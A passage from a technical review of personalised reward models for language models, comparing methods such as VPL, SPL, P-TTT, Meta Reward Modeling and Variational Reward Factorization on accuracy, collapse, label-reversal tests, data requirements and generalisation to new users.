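| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

(The text describes these figures as measuring how well each reward model ranks answers, but the caption calls them win rates.) With five choices, VPL does as well as PReF, but it stops improving after ten. PAL scores low here despite reaching 92% on summary length, perhaps because these users differ in many more ways.

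PReF also includes a small study with 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices, which the method used to estimate their weights. The volunteers then compared GPT-4o's ordinary answers with personalised versions, and preferred the personalised ones in 67% of comparisons (95% interval 57 to 77%). As in FSPO's human study, nobody saw answers personalised for someone else, so part of the advantage may come from qualities that most people like.

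Variational Reward Factorization combines a distribution over users with shared rewards, and Meta Reward Modeling trains shared rewards and starting weights that adapt quickly to a new user. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) uses a few examples of a group's preferences to predict the group's choices among fixed answers to other questions. Poddar and colleagues point out that GPO does not focus on comparing long chatbot answers.

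### When the reward model ignores the user vector

VPL's training objective can be satisfied without personalisation. If the reward model predicts choices about as well without z, the encoder can reduce the penalty to zero by giving every user the same standard normal distribution. The vector z is then random noise, and the personalised reward model has become a shared one. Researchers call this posterior collapse and had already seen it in other models that compress data this way. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports it in VPL, where replacing a user's vector with random noise made almost no difference to the predictions of collapsed models.

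They suggest two causes. Compressing several long texts and noisy choices into one vector is hard, so z is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns not to use it. The reward model also receives the full prompt and answer, which are often enough to predict the more popular choice.

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, found the same failure when each user's data stayed on that user's own device. With so little data in one place, the penalty outweighed the benefit of predicting choices. One of their remedies addresses the reward model's tendency to predict choices without using z. When the base model already strongly favoured some answers over others, they removed its contribution to the prediction at random in half of the training steps, so that the prediction had to come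 from z.

### Reversing every choice

Kim and Kim devised a simple test for collapse. They swap the chosen and rejected answers in each of a user's context pairs, which creates an imaginary user with the opposite taste, and run both the original and swapped pairs through the encoder. If a cat lover's real choices and the swapped ones, which favour dogs, give the same distribution, the vector cannot contain the preference for cats.

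The test used the Pets dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, VPL produced the same mean and variance for both users, so it had collapsed. It did not collapse with Llama 3.2 3B, where reversing the labels changed the sign of the mean (μ_swap ≈ −μ) but not the variance. This makes sense, because the mean represents the direction of a user's preference and the variance represents how much the pairs reveal about it. Oddly, in the paper's results the 8B model has an accuracy of 75% on Pets, compared with 61% for a shared model, although full collapse would make them equal. The vector may have kept some information that doesn't depend on which answer the user preferred.

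Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) turns the test into a training target. It adds the loss

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)), where ℓ = ln σ².

The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is therefore zero when reversing the choices reverses the mean and leaves the variances unchanged. If the means are identical, the first term is 1.

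SPL also replaces the normal distribution with a more flexible one. A normal distribution has a single peak, but users may form several groups. SPL draws a vector from the normal distribution and transforms it in two steps, each of the form

z_new = shift(z, c_d) + scale(z, c_s) × z,

with c_d = ½(c − c_swap) and c_s = ½(c + c_swap). Here c is a further output of the encoder, and c_swap is the same output for the reversed user. Reversing the choices changes the sign of c_d but not of c_s, so only the shift receives information about which way the taste runs. Finally, SPL uses z to rescale and shift the answer's embedding, which gives the vector more influence over the score.

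The table shows accuracy and the share of "active units", the numbers in the vector whose mean varies noticeably from one user to another.

| Dataset and model | Shared model | VPL | SPL | Active in VPL | Active in SPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UF-P-2, Llama 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| UF-P-2, Llama 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| UF-P-4, Llama 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
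| UF-P-4, Llama 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

SPL gains 4.5 to 5 points over VPL on UF-P-4, far more than chance would explain with 12,084 test samples. On UF-P-2 it gains about one point, which could be chance. (A shared model should score 50% on the original UF-P-2, so Kim and Kim's version must include pairs on which the two users agree.)

On UF-P-2, about 90% of VPL's vector varies between users, yet VPL is no more accurate than the shared model. Variation in the vector therefore doesn't guarantee personalisation, because the reward model may not use it. The penalty can't be the only cause of collapse. When Kim and Kim made it ten times weaker on UF-P-2, which should have made collapse less likely, the share of VPL's vector that varied between users fell to zero with both models.

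It is less clear that the added loss is what prevents collapse. Leaving it out lowered accuracy on UF-P-4 by 3 points with the 3B model but by only 0.1 with the 8B model. The split between c_d and c_s, which also uses the reversed choices, mattered more at 8B, where an ordinary transformation without the split scored 60.6%. SPL takes barely longer to train than VPL. With a quarter of the labels reversed at random, it still scored 61.4% with the 3B model. But its advantage shrinks when users supply little data. With two to four context pairs, it scored 58.1%, against 56.9% for the shared model.

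### The same test on demonstrations

A user's past choices can also be put directly in the reward model's prompt, without an encoder, as SynthesizeMe does with its demonstrations for an LLM judge. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models trained this way use the information about which answer the user preferred. The models are given four past choices, with the answers labelled as chosen or rejected, and then score a new answer.

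The researchers took target pairs that a model had predicted correctly and reversed the labels on some of the past choices, leaving the text of the answers unchanged. The users were simulated and followed known rules, so the researchers could work out what each altered history implied. They kept a history only if every simulated user consistent with it would prefer the other answer in the target pair. A model that used the labels correctly would change its prediction every time.

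On average, the models changed only 14.05% of these predictions. Tossing a coin would have changed half of them.

Yet the models did use the past choices during training. On UF-P-2, adding them to the prompt raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% for a model built on Qwen2.5 0.5B, and from 50% to almost 100% for one built on Llama 3.2 1B. On new pairs, the same models scored 53% and 52%.

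Wang and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut, relying on the content of the past choices, such as the questions asked, instead of on which answers won. The way the data were built would make this easy. Each training example came with four past choices drawn at random from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations. Almost every example therefore had its own combination, so a model could use the combination to identify the example and memorise which answer had won. This would work perfectly in training but fail on new examples.

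Telling the model to attend to the labels did not reliably help. The share of changed predictions rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 but fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4, where accuracy also dropped by 1.7 points.

These results may not apply to SynthesizeMe's judges, which are much larger, at up to 70 billion parameters, and were not trained on the users' pairs, so they cannot have memorised them. PERSONAJUDGE found that people's own past judgements usually work better than other people's, which also suggests that LLM judges get some personal information from demonstrations. The danger is greater for developers who fine-tune a small reward model with past choices in its prompt.

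### Writing the choices into the model's weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy is Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), which uses the labels to change some of the reward model's weights for each user. Inside a language model, certain layers end by multiplying a list of activations, k, by a matrix W. For each context pair, P-TTT takes the activations at the end of the chosen answer (k⁺) and of the rejected answer (k⁻), and updates the matrix:

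W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here η is the step size, and v is a direction derived from the model's final scoring layer, v_r. Moving a layer's output along v should raise the score. The update therefore makes the model score an answer higher if its activations resemble those of answers the user chose, and lower if they resemble those of rejected answers.

Write dᵢ for k⁺ − k⁻ in pair i. After m pairs, the total change is

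W_user − W₀ = η v (d₁ + … + d_m)ᵀ.

Now take a new pair of answers, A and B, with activations k_A and k_B. If the adapted layer feeds directly into the scoring layer, the gap between their scores changes by

a = η (v_r · v) × (d₁ + … + d_m) · (k_A − k_B).

So A's score rises relative to B's if A differs from B in the same way that the user's chosen answers differed from the rejected ones. Suppose the activations measure only length and warmth, and the differences between the user's chosen and rejected answers add up to (−2, 1), because this user tends to choose shorter and warmer answers. If A is shorter than B by 1 and equally warm, then k_A − k_B is (−1, 0) and the product is (−2)(−1) + (1)(0) = 2, which favours A.

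Swapping chosen and rejected turns every dᵢ into −dᵢ, so the adjustment changes from a to −a. This follows from the form of the update, whatever the model learned in training.

Reversing the user's choices flips the sign of the adjustment, but this does not always change the prediction. If the unadapted model scores A 0.5 higher than B and the adjustment adds 1, A leads by 1.5. After the reversal, the gap is −0.5, so the model predicts B. If the unadapted model scores A 1 higher and the adjustment adds 0.5, A also leads by 1.5, but it still leads by 0.5 after the reversal. The proof also covers only one adapted layer, whereas the real models adapt every sixth layer. In the reversal test, 77.81% of P-TTT's predictions changed.

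The formula also shows that P-TTT is closer to using a user vector than it may seem. The direction v is the same for all users, so each adapted layer needs to store only the sum d₁ + … + d_m for each user. Because this is a sum, the order of the choices doesn't matter, so an old choice counts as much as a recent one.

The table gives accuracy on simulated users with four context pairs each.

| Method | UF-P-2, Qwen 0.5B | UF-P-4, Qwen 0.5B | PersonalLLM, Qwen 0.5B | UF-P-2, Llama 1B | UF-P-4, Llama 1B | PersonalLLM, Llama 1B |
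| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 60.1% | 56.0% |
| PLUS | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% | 51.4% | 58.7% | 50.8% |
| GPO | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 56.6% | 50.1% |
| VPL | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| SPL | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% |
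| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% | 70.7% | 62.3% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% | 74.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

P-TTT beats the best alternative in every column, by 2.3 to 5.85 points. The largest gain, on UF-P-2 with Qwen, is about 2.7 times its standard error on the 832 test samples, but the smallest could be chance. The whole gain disappeared when the preference-based update was replaced with training on next-word prediction, so changing the weights doesn't help unless the update uses the preference labels.

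The other methods' low scores need some caution, because Wang and colleagues ran those methods themselves, on smaller models and with few context pairs. VPL led a shared model by 25 points on UF-P-2 in its original paper, but by less than half a point when Kim and Kim tested it and when Wang and colleagues did. The data preparation and base models differed across the three papers, so it's hard to tell why the lead shrank. PLUS also did far better in its own paper, where its summariser had 3 billion parameters.

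The P-TTT results here don't include real people or models above 1 billion parameters. The shared baseline is close to 50% on two of the three datasets, so the users disagree on nearly everything tested. Real users agree more often, so personalisation would gain less.

### Text or numbers?

Neither representation is clearly more accurate on real people. In Cai and colleagues' PRISM test, VPL and the fine-tuned version of SynthesizeMe scored within 0.1 points of each other and of a shared reward model. P-GenRM, which uses text, has done better against shared models, but some of that advantage may come from its written reasoning.

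Representing users by numbers seems to work better than putting their own descriptions in a chatbot's prompt, though the comparisons don't isolate that difference. When language models judged the answers, those written with PRISM participants' own instructions beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, PReF also steered the chatbot towards high-scoring text as it wrote, which the instructions alone could not do. In PRISM-X, participants also chose the model with user vectors more often than the one with a description, but most of that advantage came from training on people's preferences in general.

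Representing a new user by numbers takes much less computation than writing a text profile. VPL needs one pass through its encoder, and PReF needs a small regression, while SynthesizeMe can take about 300 calls to a language model. P-TTT scored answers 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a model with the user's past choices in its prompt, because it doesn't reread those choices, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning a model for each user. Most of the work comes earlier, because all these methods need many users' choices to train their shared parts. An LLM judge given a written persona can work without such data.

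Text is easier for users to check than numbers, since nobody can interpret the 1,024 numbers in one of Kim and Kim's user vectors. PReF's numbers are easier to interpret because a developer can name its dimensions. Its researchers showed GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring answers on each dimension and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which resemble the traits they had used to create the synthetic users. A user could then adjust the weight on a dimension with a slider. But GPT-4 guesses these labels from a few answers. Many sets of base rewards also fit the same choices, so a real population might produce dimensions with no simple name.

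Text also works better than a user vector with commercial models that developers can reach only through prompts. Developers can put a persona, but not a vector, in the prompt of either the judge or the chatbot, so a persona can influence what the chatbot writes. PReF can still use a vector with these models through best-of-N sampling, which needs only the commercial model's drafts and a small open reward model to rank them.

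Written profiles may also fail the reversal test. A profile that records what a user asks about, such as ethics or cooking, would read much the same if the user had made the opposite choices. Researchers should test synthesised profiles by reversing a user's labels, having the model write a new profile, and checking whether the profile and the judge's verdicts change. If the profile stayed the same, that would suggest a problem with the model that writes it. If the profile changed but the verdicts didn't, that would suggest a problem with the judge. Wang and colleagues included PLUS in their accuracy comparison but report reversal results only for past choices in the prompt and for P-TTT.

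Results would be harder to interpret with real users, because their preferences follow no known rule. Researchers could see whether a prediction changed but not whether it should have. Many pairs also have an answer that almost everyone prefers. Reversing the labels on those pairs would describe a user who likes bad answers, and a judge might reasonably disregard that user. SynthesizeMe also discards guesses that don't match the labels, so it would probably discard most of them after a reversal. A fairer test would reverse only the pairs on which people tend to disagree.

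## How accuracy depends on the amount of data per user

Even a method that responds properly to a user's choices can go wrong when it has very few of them. The risk is easy to see in methods that try several candidates and keep whichever does best on held-out choices, as SynthesizeMe does with its sets of examples. Suppose ten candidate prompts each predict a user's choices with 55% accuracy, and a program compares them on three held-out choices. A single candidate gets all three right with probability 0.55³ ≈ 0.17. If the candidates' errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the ten does so is

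1 − (1 − 0.55³)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84.

The program will therefore usually find a prompt that looks perfect, even though all ten are barely better than guessing. Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, because one model writes them all from the same few choices, so the true probability is between 17% and 84%.

Three choices are also too few to identify a better candidate. If one of the ten had a true accuracy of 65%, the program would select it about 16% of the time, compared with 10% if it picked at random. Even with 100 held-out choices, the program would fail to select it about a third of the time. SynthesizeMe typically has only one to four held-out choices on PersonalRewardBench.

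### How quickly text-based methods improve

Ryan and colleagues measured how the accuracy of SynthesizeMe's 70B judge on Chatbot Arena changed as they raised the number of context pairs per user, N, from 2 to 15. At each step they kept only users with at least N pairs and sampled N from those with more. Accuracy rose by almost 0.8 points per pair, or about 10 points over the whole range, and at five pairs the judge became more accurate than the version with no user information. A straight line with that slope would put the judge about 2 points behind that version at two pairs, so a prompt built from only two pairs may be less accurate than one with no user information.

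The set of users changes along the curve. The benchmark uses 70% of a user's pairs as context, so a user needs more than 20 pairs to supply 15, which is about three times the median. The high end of the curve therefore describes the site's heaviest users, who may be easier to predict for reasons other than the amount of context. Keeping the same users and varying only N would have separated the effect of more data from the effect of which users are included.

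On PRISM, accuracy did not rise with more context in the same way. Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because participants had only five or six conversations each, so extra pairs usually come from a longer conversation on the same topic. Many of the pairs also overlap, since the median user's 22 pairs come from about 14 messages. If this explanation is right, the number of topics matters more than the number of pairs. Researchers could test it by comparing the judge's accuracy when given ten pairs from one conversation with its accuracy when given ten pairs from five.

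Zhang and colleagues found a much more abrupt change when they trained the 8B version of P-GenRM with one to four past choices per user and tested it on Chatbot Arena.

| Past choices | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 59.78% | 64.62% | 72.68% | 72.50% |
| Standard error | 2.66 | 2.07 | 1.85 | 1.64 |

P-GenRM needed three choices to beat the shared reward model of the same size, which scored 67.21%. The gain in accuracy from two choices to three is 2.9 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues argue that it takes three choices to show a consistent pattern.

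A simple calculation gives this some support. Suppose a user leans one way, each choice reveals the lean correctly 70% of the time, and the model follows the majority, tossing a coin to break ties. It then identifies the lean 70% of the time with one or two choices, 78% with three or four, and 84% with five. A fourth choice adds nothing because it can only confirm the majority or create a tie. If this explains the plateau at four choices, accuracy would rise again with a fifth, but the experiment stopped at four. The method's settings may also favour three choices, because Zhang and colleagues used three everywhere else. They list this dependence as a limitation.

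### Learning a starting point: Meta Reward Modeling

A method that represents each user by a set of numbers can need less data if it has fewer numbers to fit and starts from a good guess. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), by Cai and colleagues, does both. Like PReF, it scores an answer with a weighted sum of shared base rewards, but it uses only two of them. Doubling both weights doesn't change how the model ranks answers, so differences between users' rankings come essentially from the balance between the two weights.

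Every user begins with the same weights, w₀. The system then takes one step that makes the user's own choices more probable. For a single choice, let d be the list of differences between the chosen and rejected answers on each base reward. The step is

w_user = w₀ + α(1 − p)d,

where α is the step size and p is the probability that the starting weights gave to the choice. Suppose w₀ is (1, 0.5), and the chosen answer scores 1 lower than the other on the first base reward and 1 higher on the second. The starting weights give this choice a probability of 38%. With α = 1, the step changes the weights to (0.38, 1.12), and the probability rises to 68%. A choice that the starting weights already predicted with near certainty would hardly change them.

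Training adjusts w₀ so that this single step works well. The best w₀ therefore isn't necessarily the one that predicts most people's choices before the step. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 pairs per annotator, the system uses ten pairs to take the step, measures the loss on the other 90, and then changes both w₀ and the base rewards to reduce that loss. This is meta-learning, which FSPO also uses by training on many small tasks.

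Cai and colleagues also give extra weight to the users whom the model serves badly. They multiply each user's loss L by

σ((L − τ)/γ),

where τ is the median loss among the users in the current training batch and γ is 0.5. If one user has a loss of 0.9 and another 0.5, the median is 0.7 and the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40. The factor changes gradually because dropping the well-served users altogether made training less stable.

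The table shows average accuracy across seen and unseen users. The two TL;DR columns differ in the number of training pairs per annotator, but unseen annotators supply 50 pairs in both.

| Method | PRISM | TL;DR, 100 pairs | TL;DR, 150 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared reward model | 64.4% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% | 68.6% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.3% | 68.6% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 68.8% | 69.3% |
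| MRM with newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.6% | 69.7% |

The paper reports that MRM improves on the best earlier method by about 1.5%, but that figure comes from the last row. The other methods appear to use the older embeddings, so the row above is the fairer comparison. In that row, MRM beats the shared model by 0.5 points on PRISM and by 1.0 and 1.2 points on TL;DR. LoRe, which fits each user's weights without a learned starting point, does worse than the shared model on PRISM, where users have few pairs, and slightly better on TL;DR, where they have many.

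Cai and colleagues also varied the number of choices from each unseen user. Every method they tested became steadily more accurate with more choices. MRM was the most accurate throughout, and its lead was clearest with very few choices. LoRe improved noticeably only with larger numbers of choices.

It is unclear how much of MRM's lead comes from adapting to each user. The learning rate on PRISM is 0.001, so with MRM's optimiser, one step should change each weight by only about 0.001. Two users' rankings can then differ noticeably only if the base rewards produce very large scores. Some of the lead may come from the training procedure, which would help even if the model never saw the user's choices. Testing the model with w₀ unchanged for everyone would show how much adaptation contributes, but the experiments don't include this test.

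The table shows accuracy for unseen PRISM users after removing one part of the method at a time. The extra weight on badly served users makes little difference to accuracy.

| Version | All users | Lowest-scoring half | Lowest-scoring tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 64.9% | 53.2% | 37.9% |
| No extra weight on badly served users | 64.5% | 52.7% | 37.2% |
| No learned starting point | 63.1% | 51.4% | 36.1% |

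The learned starting point adds 1.8 points in every column, while the extra weight adds 0.4 to 0.7, no more than the typical variation between random splits of the users. Concentrating the weight on the hardest tenth of users instead of the hardest half lowered accuracy both overall and for the worst-served users. A likely reason is that a high loss can come from inconsistent choices or bad luck on a small number of pairs, as well as from unusual taste, and reweighting can't fix the first two. With about nine test pairs per user, as in Lee and colleagues' version of PRISM, chance alone would put the lowest-scoring tenth near 37% accuracy.

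### Keeping track of uncertainty: Variational Reward Factorization

MRM gives every user a single set of weights, however little evidence there is for them. Lee and colleagues designed Variational Reward Factorization (VRF) to record how reliable the estimate is. An encoder reads each of the user's context pairs separately and produces a normal distribution with a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for each of 64 numbers. The system combines these distributions into one for the user, weighting each choice by its precision, 1/σᵢ²:

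μ_user = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²), and σ²_user = 1 / Σ(1/σᵢ²).

Here is the calculation for one of the 64 numbers and three choices.

| Choice | Mean | Variance | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 2 | 0.5 |

The combined mean is (4 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1.0) / 6.5 ≈ 0.72, and the combined variance is 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15. A plain average of the means would be 0.2. The third choice has a mean of −1.0, but the encoder gives it a precision of only 0.5, so it gets 8% of the weight.

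VRF then compares the user's distribution with those of 8 or 12 shared "preference bases", each with its own reward function. The closer a base's mean and spread are to the user's, the more weight its reward function gets. If one base had a mean of 1 and another a mean of −1, both with about the user's spread, their reward functions would get weights of roughly 95% and 5% for this user. VRF thus uses patterns learned from all users to supplement a user's limited data, much as P-GenRM uses rubrics from similar users.

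The model also becomes less confident when the base rewards disagree. Suppose a user's weights are split equally between two of them. One scores answer A 3 points above answer B, and the other scores A 1 point below B. The average gap is 1, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to a 73% chance that the user prefers A. The variance of the gap is 4, so VRF divides the average by √(1 + π × 4/8) ≈ 1.6, which lowers the chance to 65%. The division never changes which answer the model ranks higher. It affects accuracy only through training, where pairs with a large variance have less influence.

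VRF's measure of uncertainty about the user, σ²_user, is flawed because it ignores whether the user's choices agree. Its formula contains the variances of the separate choices but not their means. If two choices have means of 1 and −1 and variances of 0.25 each, the combined mean is 0 and the combined variance is 0.125, so the estimated uncertainty halves even though the choices conflict. Lee and colleagues intend the variance to reflect diverse preferences as well as scarce data, but it can reflect diverse preferences only if the encoder assigns high variances to the individual choices.

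On PRISM, VRF scored 61.8%, compared with 60.1% for a shared model and 60.8% for PAL, the best of the other personalised methods. Lee and colleagues then gave the models one, three, five, seven or nine choices from each unseen user. VRF was the most accurate at every number of choices, and its lead over PAL was largest with a single choice, at 1.9 points. These results come from a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The ranking of methods also varies between papers: PAL beat the shared model here but scored 2.9 points below it in Cai and colleagues' PRISM test.

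Precision weighting accounts for only a small part of the result. Replacing it with a plain average lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on both PRISM and TL;DR. Replacing the variance-adjusted loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered PRISM accuracy to 58.2%, below that of the shared model. So on PRISM, the bases and personal weights reduced accuracy unless training also discounted uncertain pairs.

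VRF's predicted probabilities are more reliable than its gain in accuracy might suggest. Lee and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. On PRISM, the average gap was 8.4 points for the shared model and 2.7 for VRF. On TL;DR, VRF reduced the gap from 13.5 to 7.6 points with 100 training pairs per annotator, but increased it slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, with 150. A developer could also correct an overconfident shared model by dividing all its scores by a constant, but Lee and colleagues don't report how VRF compares with this method.

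### Choosing which questions to ask

A developer can also get more out of a few choices by deciding what to ask. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports that PReF needs 10 to 20 answers to estimate a new user's weights, and that five were enough to beat a standard reward model on simulated users. It chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Write d for the differences between two answers on the base rewards. The uncertainty about that pair is proportional to

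√(dᵀH⁻¹d), with H = Σ pₛ(1 − pₛ)dₛdₛᵀ + βI.

The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, pₛ is the predicted probability for question s, and β is the strength of the penalty on large weights. H is large in directions that past questions have covered well.

Suppose the base rewards measure detail and formality, and β is 0.1. The user has compared four pairs of answers that differed by 1 in detail and were equally formal, and the model gave each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Then H is 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1 for detail and 0.1 for formality. The uncertainty is 1/√1.1 ≈ 0.95 for another such pair and 1/√0.1 ≈ 3.2 for a pair that differs by 1 only in formality, so the next pair should contrast a formal answer with an informal one. PReF can steer the language model to write such a pair, so it doesn't have to find one in a collection.

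This works better than asking about the pair for which the model's prediction is least certain. A user's choice between two nearly identical answers is hard to predict but reveals almost nothing about their preferences. PReF avoids such pairs because their d is close to zero. The formula also suggests that more pairs from the same PRISM conversation may add little, because they mostly increase H in directions it already covers.

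PReF's questions can only be about qualities that its base rewards measure. If none of the base rewards measures humour, no question will cover it, but PReF's uncertainty will still shrink. VPL's way of choosing questions halved the number needed in a simulated task, but it has a similar limit because the questions can only refine the user vector that training has produced.

Answering 15 questions before using a chatbot is also a burden. Ryan and colleagues suggest spreading the work out by using PersonalRewardBench's filter for personalisable questions to decide when a chatbot should show two answers and ask which is better. Users would then choose between answers to their own questions, whereas PReF selects the prompts.

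### When to fall back on the shared model

A personalised model fitted to too little data can do much worse than a shared one. Lee and colleagues tested PReF on PersonalLLM, with simulated users who each give nearly all their weight to one of ten reward models. On users in the training data, who had 45 context pairs each, PReF scored 94.4% and the shared model scored 90.3%. On unseen users, who had nine pairs each, PReF scored 81.1% and the shared model scored 90.5%. The amount of data was not the only difference, because PReF had also learned its base rewards from the first group. Nine pairs were still clearly too few here, although five were enough in PReF's own experiments.

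One reason is that the shared model is already much more accurate on PersonalLLM, so a new user's choices have to improve on 90% accuracy. Each pair there contrasts a user's favourite of eight answers with their least favourite, and most users agree on which is which. In PReF's experiments, users often differed in traits such as a liking for short answers.

PReF's penalty on large weights probably makes this worse. It pulls a new user's weights towards zero, where every answer gets the same score. After one choice, the fitted weights are a multiple of d for that choice. If the base rewards measure accuracy and formality, and the user picks the more formal of two equally accurate answers, PReF gives formality a positive weight and accuracy none, although nearly everyone cares about accuracy. A penalty that pulled the weights towards those of the average user would keep the weight on accuracy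 and add some for formality. MRM's starting point has this effect, because a user with no choices gets w₀. The model then falls back on a shared reward automatically, and moves away from it as evidence accumulates.

Methods without this property need a rule for when to switch from the shared model to the personalised one. Comparing the two on each user's held-out choices would take too much data. For example, if the personalised model is right 70% of the time, the shared one is right 65% of the time, and they disagree on 15% of pairs, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 470 choices from that user. It is more practical to pool users and find the number of choices at which the personalised model becomes more accurate on average. For P-GenRM on Chatbot Arena, that number is three. SynthesizeMe's judge overtakes an unpersonalised judge at five, but remains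 far less accurate than the shared reward model. If its gain of 0.8 points per pair continued, it would need more than 20 pairs to match that model.

A threshold based on averages will still be wrong for some people, since someone with unusual tastes benefits from personalisation with less data than someone who agrees with the majority. VRF's variance could in principle set the threshold for each user. Lee and colleagues divided unseen PRISM users into three groups by this variance and found VRF the most accurate method in all three, which suggests that it may not need a separate fallback. But a user who gives contradictory answers can end up in the low-variance group.

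For most people on a site like Chatbot Arena, who cast fewer than five votes, the fallback is what they would actually get.

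## New users, new topics and changing preferences

A reward model with plenty of data can still fail when the choices it has to predict differ from those it learned from. Researchers call such a difference distribution shift. For a personalised reward model, it can take four forms:

- the users are new, and none of their choices went into training the shared parts of the model;
- the topics are new, as when a user who has only asked about cooking asks about politics;
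- the data come from another source, with different prompts and answers, or a different way of recording preferences;
- the user is the same, but time has passed or the situation has changed.

Most experiments change several of these at once, so a drop in accuracy often has more than one possible cause.

| Test | Users | Topics | Data source | Months between learning and test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
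| PLUS on a sixth PRISM conversation | same | new | same | no |
| PLUS on held-out PRISM participants | new | new | same | no |
| PLUS on Pets with rabbits and birds | new | new | same | no |
| SynthesizeMe's persona-writing prompt, from PRISM to Chatbot Arena | new | new | new | no |
| Models trained on Chatbot Arena, tested on Personalized RewardBench | new | new | new | no |
| P-GenRM, from PersonalRewardBench to LaMP-QA | new | new | new | no |

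PersonalRewardBench also separates training users from test users, but not for every model. Ryan and colleagues trained the shared scalar model on everything except the test users' target pairs, so its training data included those users' context pairs. That model's lead over the SynthesizeMe judges was therefore not measured on unseen users.

### Unseen users

Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on data from 1,000 PRISM participants and tested it on both known and new users. For known users, the reward model predicted choices in a sixth conversation after training on the other five. The new users were 308 participants whose conversations and profiles were absent from the training data.

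| What the reward model knows about the user | Known users, new conversation | Unseen users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (shared reward model) | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Nothing, but it estimates how much opinions vary | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| User vector (VPL) | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Past choices, unsummarised | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Summary by an untrained model | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Summary by PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
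| Self-stated preferences | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS goes from 3.1 points above the shared model to 3.2 points below it. If each test had about 1,000 pairs, either gap could be chance. But all five methods that use information about the individual beat the shared model on known users, and none of them does on unseen users. (This is less convincing than it looks, because one lucky score for the shared model would affect all five comparisons.)

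Nam and colleagues suggest that the shared models succeed by predicting what the majority prefers, and that PRISM is too small for the range of tastes in it. The users in the last row had stated their preferences themselves, so a bad guess about what they wanted can't explain the result. The reward model seems to have trouble applying a description to somebody new. PRISM participants rated eight qualities from 0 to 100, and nearly everyone will have a unique set of ratings, so the ratings can work like an ID number during training. Demographics seemed to help in the same way in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment, until the researchers tested new annotators. Reinforcement learning may have made this worse for PLUS. It raised accuracy by 1.6 points on known users and lowered it by 2.6 on unseen ones, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

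The summaries seem to transfer better than the reward model that uses them. GPT-4o predicted the choices of unseen PRISM users with 65.9% accuracy without a summary and 72.1% with one generated by PLUS. GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without a summary. As with known users, the summaries may have helped GPT-4o mostly by describing what people in general like.

Personalised models sometimes keep their advantage on new users. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Variational Reward Factorization kept a small lead on unseen PRISM users.

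### From cats and dogs to rabbits and birds

PLUS does much better when the new users are simulated. Nam and colleagues trained each method on the cat and dog lovers in the Pets dataset and tested it on users who prefer rabbits or birds. Each new user supplied three past choices, and the reward model then chose between an answer about rabbits and one about birds. The table gives the average of three training runs on 200 test pairs, with 95% intervals.

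| Method | Accuracy on rabbits and birds |
| --- | --- |
| Shared reward model | 49.5% ± 6.5 |
| User vector (VPL) | 44.8% ± 10.0 |
| Past choices, unsummarised | 72.5% ± 7.8 |
| Summary by an untrained model | 85.8% ± 10.0 |
| Summary by PLUS | 93.7% ± 10.0 |
| True preferences | 100% |

VPL and the model given past choices had both scored 100% on cats and dogs. VPL's user vector probably recorded whether a user liked cats or dogs, which doesn't help with a choice between rabbits and birds. The model given past choices had apparently learned rules that were partly general and partly specific. A written summary can name the new animal, and the reward model then needs to find the answer that mentions it.

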